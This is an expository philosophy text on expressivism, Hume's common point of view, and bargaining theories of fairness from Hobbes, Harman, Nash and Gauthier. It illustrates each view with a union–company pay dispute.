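The judgement that the company ought to raise pay if prices have risen corresponds to the set {A, B}, because those are the plans that raise pay in that case. The judgement that it ought to raise pay if prices are flat corresponds to {A, C}. Someone might also judge that if the company ought to raise pay when prices are flat, then it ought to raise pay when they have risen. Only plan C conflicts with this conditional judgement, because it raises pay when prices are flat but not when they have risen, so the judgement corresponds to {A, B, D}.

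A union member who accepts the conditional, and also thinks that the company ought to raise pay when prices are flat, is left with plan A, the only plan in both {A, B, D} and {A, C}. Since A is also in {A, B}, she is committed to thinking that the company ought to raise pay when prices have risen. On Gibbard's account, an argument about what to do is valid if every hyperplan that fits all the premises also fits the conclusion. The method copies a standard treatment of factual sentences, which represents each sentence by the set of possible worlds where it is true.

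Many judgements, such as "the company has made a profit and ought to share it", mix facts and plans. Gibbard represents these judgements by pairs, each made up of a possible world and a hyperplan. The judgement about profit fits every pair whose world is one where the company has made a profit and whose hyperplan includes sharing it there.

If the managers think that the company ought to hold pay even when prices have risen, their judgement corresponds to {C, D}. This set has no plan in common with the union's {A, B}, so the two sides cannot complete their plans in the same way unless someone changes their mind. Each side can use the sets to work out what it would have to give up to be consistent, but not to settle which side should give way.

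### Three ways of not thinking that you ought

The word "not" causes a further difficulty. Suppose that Ana has an invitation to a wedding. Someone who denies that Ana thinks she ought to go could mean any of three things:

- Ana has not concluded that she ought to go, perhaps because she hasn't thought about it.
- Ana thinks it is not the case that she ought to go, because it would be fine either to go or to stay at home.
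- Ana thinks that she ought not to go.

If Ana's thinking that she ought to go is simply planning to go, then not thinking that she ought to go is lacking a plan to go, and thinking that she ought not to go is planning not to go. This leaves no state of mind to match her thinking that it is not the case that she ought to go.

The four hyperplans have the same defect. To represent the judgement that it is *not* the case that the company ought to raise pay when prices have risen, we remove A and B. This leaves {C, D}, which also represents the different judgement that the company ought to hold pay. Someone in the author's position might well need the weaker judgement, because she might think that the company may either raise pay or hold it, and that neither would be unfair.

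Gibbard's remedy is to let hyperplans permit more than one act. In each circumstance, a plan can require a rise, require a freeze or allow either, which makes nine plans in the example instead of four. Three of them require a rise when prices have risen. Removing those leaves six, and only three of the six require a freeze in that circumstance, so denying that a rise is required is no longer the same as judging that a freeze is required.

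The formal problem is solved, but we still need to know what state of mind someone is in when she allows either act. If Ana thinks that both going and staying home would be fine, she has no plan to go and no plan to stay. The same is true if she just hasn't decided. Expressivists might distinguish the two cases by saying that when she is indifferent, but not when she is undecided, she disagrees with anyone who rules out staying. But they would then be using disagreement to explain what it is to have one of these plans, when they wanted to use clashing plans to explain disagreement. Dreier argues that Gibbard's solution is incomplete until somebody says what disagreement is.

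### How an expressivist can admit mistakes

If a value judgement expresses an attitude, it is not obvious how someone can think that her own judgements might be mistaken, or that cruelty would be wrong even if she approved of it. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can say both. He calls his approach quasi-realism because he aims to make sense of what realists say about value while assuming nothing beyond attitudes.

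On Blackburn's view, as Suikkanen summarises it in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, a speaker who says "I might be wrong about this" is expressing the thought that her attitudes may not be those of someone whose moral attitudes she approves of. For example, a manager who admires people who listen before they judge may suspect that he hasn't listened to the machinists. He can then doubt his verdict on the pay rise without supposing that there is any independent fact about fairness.

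This resembles idealising subjectivism, which holds that things are good because the improved person would approve of them. For Blackburn, however, the manager is evaluating his own way of judging, and his idea of a better judge is one more attitude that he could come to question.

Andy Egan raised a difficulty for this account in 2007. Suppose one of the manager's convictions is so deep that it would survive every change he would count as an improvement. If being mistaken means holding a view he would give up after such improvements, he can't be mistaken about this one. Yet he can easily think that somebody else is wrong about an equally stable conviction. It would be strange if he could know, just by understanding what a mistake is, that he alone was safe from errors of this kind. Blackburn could reply that his account was never meant to define a mistake, but he would then need to explain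 in some other way what the manager is worried about when he doubts his deepest convictions.

Blackburn's treatment of "it would be wrong even if I approved of it" is more convincing. Someone who says this about cruelty imagines having come to approve of it, but she judges that situation by the attitudes she has now, so she disapproves of the cruelty there too. Similarly, a union member can say that a pay freeze would still be unfair if the company talked him into liking it. He knows that he would then disagree, but he rejects that view now.

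### Whether expressivism collapses into subjectivism

If expressing approval were a way of reporting it, expressivists would face the same objections as simple subjectivists. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have argued that expressivists can't avoid this. They say that English speakers have in effect agreed to call an act wrong only when they disapprove of it. To keep to this agreement, a sincere speaker must believe that she disapproves. Jackson and Pettit conclude that what she says is true if she does disapprove and false otherwise, which is what simple subjectivists hold.

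Critics have mostly attacked the last step. Michael Ridge points out that a person who sincerely says that grass is green may also have to believe that she believes it. But her statement is true because of the colour of grass, whatever she believes about herself. Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar add that people can agree to use a sentence only when they are in a certain state of mind without agreeing to use it to report that state.

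Dreier makes a similar point with commands. You can properly say "Open the door!" only if you are willing to command somebody, but "Open the door! Therefore, I have commanded something" is hardly an inference. "Abortion is wrong" also does not logically imply "I have at least one moral attitude", as it would if the first sentence reported the speaker's disapproval. These replies seem to defeat the argument as Jackson and Pettit stated it.

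Suikkanen agrees that the replies are plausible but offers another argument, which doesn't depend on when moral sentences are true. He starts from a premise that Blackburn and Gibbard both accept, that a sentence can be used to make meaningful statements only if there are norms for using it correctly. He then claims it is trivially true that an act is wrong if and only if I can now correctly use the sentence "it is wrong" about that act. The expressivist has to explain when I can do so. If she answers that I can do so when and only when I disapprove of the act, it follows that the act is wrong if and only if I disapprove of it.

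This conclusion implies that, as things are, I disapprove of all wrong acts and no others, which hardly anyone believes about himself. It doesn't imply that my disapproval makes an act wrong, or that the act would stop being wrong if I changed my mind.

An expressivist's best response is probably to distinguish two meanings of "correctly". If I call an act wrong while disapproving of it, I have used the word sincerely and in accordance with its meaning. Whether I was also right to call it wrong is a moral question, and I express an attitude when I answer it. The trivial claim is trivial only if "correctly" means that I would be right, while the claim about disapproval is plausible only if it means that I would be sincere. If this is right, the two claims can't be combined to reach the subjectivist conclusion.

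The expressivist still has to explain why people treat being right about value as more than a matter of each speaker's attitudes. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, attributes one explanation to several philosophers, including Blackburn. On this explanation, people have a policy of holding everyone's moral judgements to the same basic standards, and the policy may exist because it helps bring their attitudes into agreement. This would explain why neither negotiator is satisfied to hear that the rise is fair for the union and unfair for the company. But both can follow the policy and still disagree about the rise, since the union can use the cost of living as the standard for everyone while the company uses the going rate.

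## Correcting approval from a common point of view

Two people can agree to judge everyone by the same standards and still each want those standards to be their own. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described how they could find a shared standard. Like Ayer and Stevenson after him, Hume thought that moral judgements come from feeling. But he tied them to what people feel when they consider someone from a point of view that anybody can take up, so a person's present approval can be mistaken. Hume wanted to correct many people's approvals so that they could agree about somebody else, whereas idealising subjectivists correct one person's approval to find out what is good for her.

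### Why uncorrected feelings conflict

Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the way feelings pass from one person to another, as motion passes from one string to others wound equally tight. Someone who watches an assistant heat the irons for an operation feels dread before the surgeon has touched the patient. Similarly, when we think about a generous man, we share the pleasure of the people he helps, and this leads us to approve of him.

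Hume saw an objection to this theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our own countrymen than with foreigners. Yet an English reader who learns of equally honest men in England and China will say they are equally good. If esteem doesn't vary with sympathy, it seems to come from something else.

Hume replied that our feelings vary but that we correct for this when we judge. A man may feel more affection for his hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books. He doesn't conclude that the servant has the better character, because he knows he would have admired Brutus more if they had lived near each other. We also don't say that a beautiful face becomes less beautiful when we see it from twenty paces away. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) likens the difference between feeling approval and judging someone virtuous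 to the difference between a thing's looking blue and our judging that it is blue.

People have two reasons to make these corrections. A stranger may soon become a friend, so a man who judged only by his present feelings would keep changing his verdicts on people who hadn't changed. He would also keep disagreeing with others, whose positions differ from his, and Hume thought they could hardly hold a reasonable conversation. *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy* (2018) describes Louis Loeb's reading, which emphasises stability. On Loeb's account, moral judgements are justified if they come from mechanisms that tend to produce stable judgements, and the corrections relieve the "cognitive dissonance" that varying sympathies cause.

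Hume calls these conflicts contradictions, but Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, points out that they can't yet be contradictions between statements. If one person calls a man virtuous and another says he isn't, they contradict each other only if they share a standard for using the word. Until then, only their feelings conflict. This can happen even when neither person is selfish. If two children fight, each parent may side with their own child out of sympathy and object to how the other parent treats that child, so telling both parents to forget their own interests wouldn't end the quarrel.

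### Three corrections

The easiest correction is to set aside one's own interest. Hume says that we don't blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake, because we expect people to be somewhat selfish. In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he explains how this correction affects the words people use. A man who calls another his enemy or rival is speaking about his own situation, and nobody else has to share his hostility. But if he calls the other man vicious, he expects everyone who hears him to disapprove of that man too, so he has to appeal to something they can all respond to, such as the harm the other man's character does to society.

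The two kinds of language are easy to mix up. A soldier may hate the man he is fighting, but Hume thinks the soldier can reflect that his opponent is also serving his own country. Hume also noticed that angry people often accuse an opponent of malice or injustice when he is only their enemy. So a speaker can use the word "vicious" without taking up the common point of view.

Hume tells a judge who has set his own interest aside to consider how a person's character affects that person and the people who deal with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the judge sympathises with each of them in turn. Hume expects different judges to agree because these people are the same whoever is judging. The judge should also consider the effects a character usually has, since luck can prevent them. Hume writes that "Virtue in rags is still virtue", so a generous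 man in prison is still generous even if he cannot help anybody.

Feelings may not follow these corrections. Hume admits that people seldom love what is far away or forgive opposition, even when it is justified. But people can at least correct what they say. Someone who says that an ancient crime was as bad as one committed next door may feel much less about the ancient one. She means that it would have upset her as much if it had happened next door.

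This makes the account more believable, because it doesn't require people to feel equally for everyone. It also limits what the account can achieve, because people can agree that a character is bad and still do nothing about it. Hume remarks that a badly planned house can displease him on its owner's behalf although he wouldn't give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

### How much a spectator has to know

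Hume often refers to the approval of a "spectator", and many philosophers, including John Rawls and Roderick Firth, have taken him to mean an ideal one. In his own theory, from a 1952 paper, Firth describes an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone experiences, has no interests or emotions that favour particular people, and is consistent. Firth said that any plausible description of this observer would be "a partial description of God". On his theory, a character is good if such an observer would approve of it.

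Suppose we want to know whether a brusque but very skilful surgeon has a good character. On Sayre-McCord's reading of Hume, we should sympathise with her and with the people who deal with her, such as her patients, nurses and family. The size of this circle depends on the kind of character we are judging and the information we can all get. For a statesman, it may include his whole country. Firth's observer would take account of everybody the surgeon's character affects, including patients abroad whose doctors learned from her, and would know exactly how each of them felt.

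Sayre-McCord thinks there is a good reason that Hume's spectator is not an ideal observer. People need the common point of view to resolve their conflicts, so they have to be able to use it together. The surgeon's colleagues can ask her nurses what she is like and correct each other's mistakes, but they can't consult an ideal observer.

People could still try to guess the verdict of Firth's observer. Sayre-McCord grants that this might be enough to resolve their conflicts, but he thinks it unlikely, because people who disagree about the surgeon's effects on everyone would also disagree about what the observer would see. This is a strong argument against using Firth's observer as a working standard. It is weaker against Firth's claim about what makes a character good, since something could be true even if nobody could find it out.

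Adam Smith imagined a spectator whom people can consult more easily than Firth's. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asks whether an impartial spectator who put himself in a person's place could share that person's feelings. To judge the surgeon, the spectator would need to know details such as how tired she was and how little time she had. If he would have been as short with the nurses in her place, he won't think her manner improper. He would also put himself in the nurses' place and ask whether he could share their resentment.

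This requires close knowledge of a few people, which makes it more practical than Firth's test. But Smith's onlooker is usually imaginary, and the surgeon and her nurses may imagine different ones. Smith thought that real bystanders help keep the imagined one impartial, and that people's moral feelings go wrong most easily when only biased friends are nearby. His test therefore works best when people can talk to someone without a stake in the matter. Hume's test has the advantage of specifying which people everyone should consider, even when nobody impartial is present.

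### Found in human nature or made together

Hume's method may not produce the agreement he expected. In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe collects several objections from other scholars. The surgeon may be kind to her patients and cruel to her children, so spectators who consider different people around her will judge her character differently. The people around her may also be biased. Even two spectators who consider the same people may sympathise with them to different degrees because one lives closer to them, which would bring back the variation that Hume wanted to remove.

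In the *Enquiry*, Hume seems to rely on a feeling that he calls humanity. He says that one man's ambition differs from another's, since the same event won't satisfy both, but that the humanity of one man is the humanity of everyone. If this is true, the common standard already exists in human nature, and people only have to stop letting other feelings override it. Ben-Moshe objects that people differ greatly in how much they care about others, and that stepping back from one's own position needn't change this.

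Jacqueline Taylor reads the *Enquiry* differently. She thinks people construct the common point of view together, through conversation and argument. Her evidence includes Hume's remark that exchanging sentiments in conversation "makes us form" a general standard. Ben-Moshe replies that this could mean people form the standard in order to converse, just as a desire for ice cream makes someone go to the parlour. But he agrees that shared reasoning is useful, and builds it into his own version of the theory.

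His version has two stages:

- Each spectator sympathises with at least some of the people in at least some of the circles in which a person moves. The spectator learns some of the facts in this way and becomes a little less partial.
- The spectators then compare what they have learned and how they have reacted. They aim at full knowledge of the person's effects on everyone in her circles, and at sympathy without bias.

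No single spectator is likely to reach this goal, but it defines what the group is trying to do. It also means that a whole community can be wrong. If a hospital's doctors all agreed that the surgeon was a fine woman because none of them had spoken to a nurse, their agreement wouldn't make her one.

Ben-Moshe believes that spectators with full knowledge and unbiased sympathy would agree, but this isn't obvious. Two people who know everything about the surgeon and favour neither her patients nor her nurses might still differ, with one more moved by fear and the other by humiliation. He could call this difference a bias too, but then he would have to say how strongly an unbiased person is moved by each.

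Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, rejects the assumption behind much of this debate and argues that, on Hume's theory, people have the same moral feelings automatically. Hume describes a man hanging high up in an iron cage, who can't help imagining a fall although he knows the cage will hold. Chamberlain thinks moral approval works similarly. We associate generosity with happiness, so the idea of a generous man pleases us whether he lives in England or China, and even if we know he can't help anyone. On this reading of the *Enquiry*, we take the common point of view just by expressing these calm feelings and leaving out affection, envy and the rest, without correcting our moral feelings at all.

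As Chamberlain acknowledges, Hume's *Treatise* seems to describe corrections to moral feeling, but Chamberlain argues that Hume can't consistently combine these with his account of how the feelings arise. If Chamberlain is right, people need less effort to reach a common standard, but that standard would still depend on what they have learned to associate with happiness. Someone raised among ruined gamblers and someone raised among successful traders might have quite different automatic feelings about risk-taking, so they would still have to compare their experiences.

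### Monks and other difficult cases

Some differences between cultures are compatible with Hume's view. A fierce temper may protect people in a country without police but only frighten them in a peaceful town. A spectator applying the same standard can approve of it in one place and disapprove of it in the other. Epoché Magazine (2024) describes Hume's ideal as a wide survey of the relevant perspectives on a character, much as we judge an object's shape better by considering other angles.

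Other differences are harder to resolve. As Sayre-McCord notes, nearly everyone praises courage, but people disagree about which acts are brave and which are foolhardy. Hume classed "monkish virtues" such as fasting, celibacy, silence and solitude as vices. He claimed that men of sense everywhere reject them because they are neither useful nor agreeable to anyone.

The *Treatise* recommends judging people by their effects on those around them, but most of the people around a monk are other monks, who may find his silence agreeable and his fasting encouraging. Hume would say that superstition has corrupted their feelings. He can correct them on a matter of fact if they like the fasting only because they think it pleases God and they are wrong about God, but not if they value self-denial for its own sake. Hume could include the monk's parents, who miss their son, but then the verdict would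 depend on which people he chose to include.

The common point of view therefore works best when people disagree because their situations differ, and helps less when they would still want different things in the same situation.

### Why someone with a stake should take it up

Hume considers a "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but cheats when he can do it safely. He admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. As reasons to be honest, Hume mentions peace of mind, a good reputation and the risk that the knave will overreach himself. He also thinks that an honest man has something better than the "worthless toys and gewgaws" the knave gains. This will persuade somebody who already cares about his character, but perhaps nobody else.

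The knave's problem, however, is mainly about how to act. He could agree that cheating is vicious and cheat anyway. He gives up much less by judging from the common point of view, and he has a reason to do it, because other people won't join in his complaints if he just tells them who his enemies are. But this is only a reason to sound impartial, which he can do by calling his enemies vicious, as angry people do.

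Smith gave a different explanation of why people take the viewpoint seriously. He imagined a humane European who would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger, but would sleep soundly after an earthquake had swallowed up the people of China, whom he had never seen. The same man would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing them to save his finger. Smith thought that benevolence was too weak to explain this, and that conscience holds the man back. He described conscience as an impartial spectator within the man who reminds him that he is only one person among many. Smith seems right that people can want to deserve approval as well as to receive it, but his explanation doesn't show why someone who lacks this wish would take the viewpoint seriously.

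### The value in the choice of viewpoint

If people have to choose a point of view, they seem to need a reason to prefer one to another, and this reason may be a value that their approvals didn't supply. Sayre-McCord compares the choice to how people settle what colour things are. They go by how things look in daylight to people with normal sight. This standard is no accident, but people might well change it if they came to see ultraviolet light. They choose daylight because it helps them talk to each other, and they don't have to believe that it reveals the true value of anything. They may adopt Hume's viewpoint for much the same reason.

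The wish to agree doesn't determine which viewpoint people should adopt, though. A village could agree to call people good if they pleased its oldest man, and everyone could apply this rule. Hume has an answer, because he also requires a feeling that everyone shares, and most of the villagers wouldn't care what pleased him. But many people feel something for those outside a person's circle, and some feel it for animals. These people may prefer a standard that counts everybody's pleasure and pain.

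Sayre-McCord replies that they have to explain why anyone should care about creatures with whom they don't sympathise. This demand is fair within Hume's theory, which has no source of value except feeling. But the people left out can make a similar demand. A wish to agree doesn't determine whose agreement is needed, so if nobody in a town sympathises with the foreign labourers who work there, the townspeople can resolve all their own conflicts without considering the labourers. The labourers have feelings too, and will reasonably ask why the standard was chosen without them.

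Ben-Moshe defends the idealised part of the standard by arguing that people already try to correct their judgments when they find that they have misjudged somebody through ignorance or partiality, and that full knowledge and unbiased sympathy continue this process. Enoch replies to defences of this kind that people correct themselves because they think there are objective facts to find. That reply would apply here too, and Ben-Moshe doesn't try to settle whether it succeeds.

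Other scholars, including Christine Korsgaard, appeal to Hume's claim that our moral sense approves of itself when we reflect on it. That would at least show that people aren't following a standard they would reject on reflection. But Ben-Moshe is right to add that reflection can be biased too. The townspeople might reflect on their standard at length and still be pleased with it.

So the common point of view brings in a value, which is agreement among a certain group of people. Most members of the group probably value agreement already, and for them the standard comes from their own approvals. It has less authority over anyone who was left out of the group or who would rather win than agree.

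### The pay report

The pay report's author could begin with the parties' language. If the union's members call the managers greedy merely for opposing them, and the managers call the union grasping, she can leave both words out. The words sound moral, but each side is using them to complain that the other is pursuing its own interest, so they belong to what Hume calls the language of self-love.

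She then has to decide what to judge. Hume usually judged characters, but he treated justice separately because a single just act can do harm. A court may take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, and we approve of the ruling only because the whole system of law benefits society. Following him, she would judge two general practices: keeping wages level with prices whenever a firm can afford it, and paying the going rate and investing the profit.

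Next she would consider the people affected by each practice. The machinists' families are losing buying power, while the owners would have to fund a pay rise. New machinery might create work for apprentices the company hasn't yet hired, or make them unnecessary. She has met the machinists but not the apprentices, so she should correct for feeling more sympathy for the machinists.

After doing all this, she might conclude that letting wages fall behind prices causes more hardship than a smaller profit does, and call the rise fair. The union and the company could both check her reasoning, because it doesn't depend on which side she belongs to. But the managers could answer from the same point of view that investment will protect more jobs over the next ten years. Part of this answer is a prediction, which Firth's observer could confirm but the author can't. The rest concerns how much a hardship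 now counts against a smaller benefit to more people later. Hume tells her to judge near and distant people alike, but not how to weigh a large loss against many small gains. If the two sides can't agree on that either, they may have to let somebody decide for them, as Hobbes recommended.

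## Settling on a judge, a convention or a bargain

Thomas Hobbes thought people with conflicting desires had to agree on whose judgement to follow, because he did not expect them to end up judging alike. Later philosophers looked for a shared standard in unspoken conventions or in the terms of a bargain, neither of which needs a judge.

### Hobbes on good and evil

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that whatever a man desires is what "he for his part calleth good", and that he calls evil whatever he hates. Hobbes held that nothing is good simply in itself and that no common rule of good and evil can be found in objects, so the rule has to come from people. Where there is no commonwealth, or state, each person supplies his own. In a commonwealth, the sovereign who represents everybody supplies it. People who disagree can also appoint an arbitrator and make his decision their rule.

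The first part of this is close to simple subjectivism. But Hobbes also thought that people could replace their own desires with somebody else's verdict. If the union and the company appoint an arbitrator, whatever she decides counts as fair between them. This faces Ayer's objection as an account of what "fair" means, since a machinist can call the award unfair without contradicting herself. It is more plausible as advice about which verdict the two sides should act on.

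Hobbes made a similar point about arithmetic. When two people get different totals from the same accounts, either may be wrong, and a crowd's agreement doesn't make a total correct. Unless they accept an arbitrator's reason as right reason, they must fight or leave the matter undecided. He compared a man who demands that reason decide, but accepts only his own, to a card player who wants trumps to be whichever suit he holds most of. The comparison with accounts is imperfect because a sum has a correct total, which the arbitrator might miss, whereas Hobbes thought that nothing in the objects themselves settles what is good or evil.

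### From private judgement to war

People differ over what is pleasant and what is reasonable, and the same man praises a thing one day and condemns it the next. Hobbes thought these differences lead to disputes and eventually to war. People can also fight when they value the same thing, as the two families who want one flat might if nobody could stop them. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting or finding allies, so it may be reasonable to attack first. Men who care about their reputation will also fight over "a different opinion", which they take as a sign of contempt.

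If everyone goes by his own judgement, no verdict binds the loser, and any of these quarrels can become a contest of strength. In *An Introduction to Moral Philosophy*, Arandia quotes Hobbes calling private judgement about good and evil a "seditious doctrine". Hobbes feared that people who believed in it would debate the state's commands and obey only those they liked.

Most disagreements about value don't end like this. Two friends can argue about a film for years without coming to blows. Hobbes could reply that they live under a state that would punish them for fighting, and he pointed out that even so people lock their doors at night. This reply shows that people need a common power to keep the peace, but not that they need a common rule for films, gardens or anything else on which they can safely differ.

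### Why the verdict binds the loser

Hobbes thought that all men agree that peace is good, however much their other desires differ. He concluded that they must also agree that the means to peace are good, and one of these means is to submit disputes to an arbitrator.

Hobbes set conditions on who could arbitrate. Nobody can judge his own case, because if one party may do so, the other may too, and the quarrel goes on. Anyone who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory is also excluded, because he has in effect taken a bribe, even if he couldn't avoid it. A shareholder in the company therefore couldn't judge the pay dispute. The arbitrator must also treat both sides equally, and if they contradict each other about the facts and there is no other evidence, he must rely on other witnesses.

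The verdict binds the loser because he promised in advance to accept it. A promise to accept only a verdict he liked would have left the parties where they started. Hobbes compared breaking such a promise to a scholar's contradicting what he maintained at the start of a debate. He applied the same reasoning to the state. A man who joins an assembly to choose a sovereign, and then votes for the losing side, has tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice. (Whether a majority vote is a good way to combine people's approvals is a separate matter.)

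Someone might still ask why he should keep his promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes attributed this question to a "fool" and answered that a man who thinks he may cheat his allies can't count on having any, since they would accept him only by mistake. That is a good answer to someone with a reputation for cheating, but a weaker one to someone whom nobody will catch. Hobbes also thought that agreements "are but words" unless there is force behind them.

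### Harman and the two rowers

Most people share many moral standards without ever having met to appoint a judge of morals. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), Gilbert Harman claimed that these standards are conventions, which people reach by continual tacit bargaining. He borrowed Hume's example of two people rowing a boat together. Each adjusts to the other until they row at the same rate, normally somewhere between the rates they would have chosen. They don't need to discuss the rate, and neither has to think it is the best one.

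People in a society bargain with unequal powers and resources, and Harman used this inequality to explain why most of us think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. We think, for example, that a doctor must not kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. Everyone can be hurt, so rich and poor alike gain from a strong rule against harm. A strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, while the rich and strong would do most of the helping. So the rich hold out for a weaker duty to help, and the poor accept it because it is better than nothing.

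This explanation also fits most people's view that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond if he would only get his coat wet. Harman's critics might have used that view against him, but the rich have a reason to agree to a duty of easy rescue because their own children might need rescuing too. Another possible explanation is that people think harming is worse than failing to help because someone who harms another causes the injury, whereas someone who fails to help usually doesn't.

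Some critics object that the explanation would undermine the duty it explains. If a poor man learns that his neighbours owe him little help only because the rich refused to promise more, he may stop thinking that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Harman can accept this, because on his view the bargaining never stops. He thought people could use some of their society's principles to criticise others, so an arrangement that follows accepted principles may still be unjust. The union could argue, for instance, that a company that already accepts a duty not to harm its workers should count their lost buying power as a harm.

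People can also imagine a bargain instead of making one. Levine (2018) describes a psychological model in which people make moral decisions by simulating a conversation among everyone affected. The model is meant to explain why people make exceptions to their rules. Pushing a man hard enough to bruise him is normally wrong, but not if it gets him out of the way of a car, because he would agree to it. An imagined bargain can include people who would be left out of a real one. But it can still favour the strong if the person imagining it expects them to hold out for more.

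### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash gave a way to calculate what the union and the company would agree to, which neither Hobbes nor Harman provides. He mentioned negotiations between an employer and a union as one application.

Suppose the union and the company have 100 units of money to divide if they reach a deal. If talks fail, the union's members will get 10 from other work, and the company will get 30 by running the plant with temporary staff. A deal is therefore worth 60 more to them in total than no deal. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from what it would get without a deal.

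If the union gets *x*, it gains *x* − 10. The company gets 100 − *x*, so it gains 70 − *x*. The product to maximise is

(*x* − 10)(70 − *x*).

The two gains always add up to 60, so we can write them as 30 + *d* and 30 − *d*. Their product is then 900 − *d*², which is largest when *d* is zero. Each side gains 30, so the union gets 40 and the company gets 60.

Now suppose a factory opens nearby and offers work to machinists, which raises the union's fallback to 30. A deal is then worth only 40 more than no deal, so each side gains 20 and they get 50 each. With no other work at all, the union would have got 35.

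| Other work for machinists | Union's fallback | Company's fallback | Union gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Some | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| A new factory | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

The cost of living, the company's profits and the machinists' work are the same in every row.

It isn't obvious why anyone should care about a product of gains. Nash derived it from conditions that he thought a solution should meet, which philosophers and economists call axioms:

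- The parties don't settle on a deal if another would be better for both of them.
- If the possible gains are the same for both sides, they gain equally.
- If they lose some options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway, they still choose the same deal.
- The result doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each side's satisfaction.

Nash built the last condition into his measure of satisfaction, or utility, which he based on people's choices between gambles. This measure has no natural unit, so we can rescale each side's gains until the deal with the largest product gives each side 1. No available deal can then give the two sides more than 2 in total, because if one did, some mixture of it and the deal giving 1 each would have a larger product. We then add imaginary deals until the options are the same for both sides, still with no total above 2. By the first two conditions, the parties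 would choose 1 each from this larger set. By the third, they would still choose it without the imaginary deals.

Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so his model leaves out threats to do anything worse than refuse a deal.

The equal gains in the table also depend on each side valuing every unit of money as much as the last. Suppose the machinists are so short of money that gaining four times as much is worth only twice as much to them. With the original fallbacks, Nash's rule gives the union a gain of 20 and the company a gain of 40, because √20 × 40 is about 179, while √30 × 30 is about 164. The union ends up with 30 instead of 40 because its members badly need a small gain and would take few risks for a larger one. Most people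 would think their poverty was a reason to pay them more.

Nash called his solutions fair bargains, but he was describing what each side should expect to get. Anyone who uses his rule as a standard of fairness also has to defend its axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) showed that different axioms lead to a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the original case each side could gain at most 60, so the result is again 40 and 60. If a law prevented the union from getting more than 50, its gain would be limited to 40. Nash's rule would still give 40 and 60, because the parties wouldn't have chosen any of the deals that the law forbids. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the gains would have to be in the ratio of 40 to 60, so the union would gain 24 and end up with 34. The company would probably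 think that the limit should count and the union that it shouldn't, and they couldn't use the mathematics to determine who is right.

### Gauthier's starting point

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier wanted to use bargaining to justify morality as well as to predict what people will agree to. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979) he agreed with John Rawls that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice, but rejected Rawls's own theory. He developed the idea in detail in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In *Rationality in Agreement*, a commentary on the book, Harman warned that the book's title could mislead. Harman thought Gauthier's view differed both from Rawls's, which relied on a hypothetical agreement made from a fair and equal position, and from his own, which relied on conventions that people have actually accepted. Gauthier asked which constraints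 it would be rational for people to accept, and to keep to, if each cared only about his own aims.

In Gauthier's bargain, each side first claims the most it could gain and then makes concessions. He measured a concession by the fraction of that gain a side gives up, and he thought rational bargainers would make the largest such fraction as small as possible. In the original pay dispute, each side claims the whole 60 and gives up half, so the result is again 40 and 60.

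More importantly, Nash accepted whatever fallbacks the two sides had, while Gauthier allowed only those that satisfy a condition he adapted from John Locke. Roughly, nobody may improve his own position by making others worse off than they would have been without him. Suppose the new factory has opened, but the company has persuaded the factory's owners not to hire union members, which keeps the union's fallback at 10. Gauthier would instead use a fallback of 30, which the union would have had without this interference, and the two sides would get 50 each.

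### The objection from power

If bargaining determines what is fair, a machinist's fair wage falls when the factory next door closes. Most people would say that the closure might force machinists to accept a lower wage, not that it makes the lower wage fair. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, treats such lopsided agreements as a hard philosophical problem. They end a conflict, but in a morally troubling way, and he admits he has no solution.

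The objection is especially serious for Hobbes, who thought that defeated people who promise to obey their conqueror in return for their lives are bound by that promise. He did tell people to treat each other as equals, but one of his reasons was that men who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms. That reason doesn't protect people who are too weak to refuse unequal terms.

Contractarians, who base moral standards on agreement, often reply that the weaker party gains too. The union gets 40 in the original deal and would have got 10 without it. This gives the union a good reason to accept, but it doesn't make the deal fair. A drowning man also gains if he hands over everything he owns for a rope. Hobbes thought that the just value of a thing is whatever the parties are content to give for it, but few people would call the drowning man's trade just.

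Gauthier can say that the price of the rope is unjust if its owner pushed the man in, but his condition doesn't help if the man fell. It corrects for the company's interference with the new factory, but not for a flood that closes it. It also does little for those who have nothing to offer in a bargain, such as animals and people with very severe disabilities.

The company might also ask why it should accept the condition, since it would get 10 more by ignoring it. Gauthier answered that people have no reason to willingly keep an agreement that began with coercion. His argument is persuasive if the machinists can work slowly or leave when they feel cheated, but the company can ignore it if they can't.

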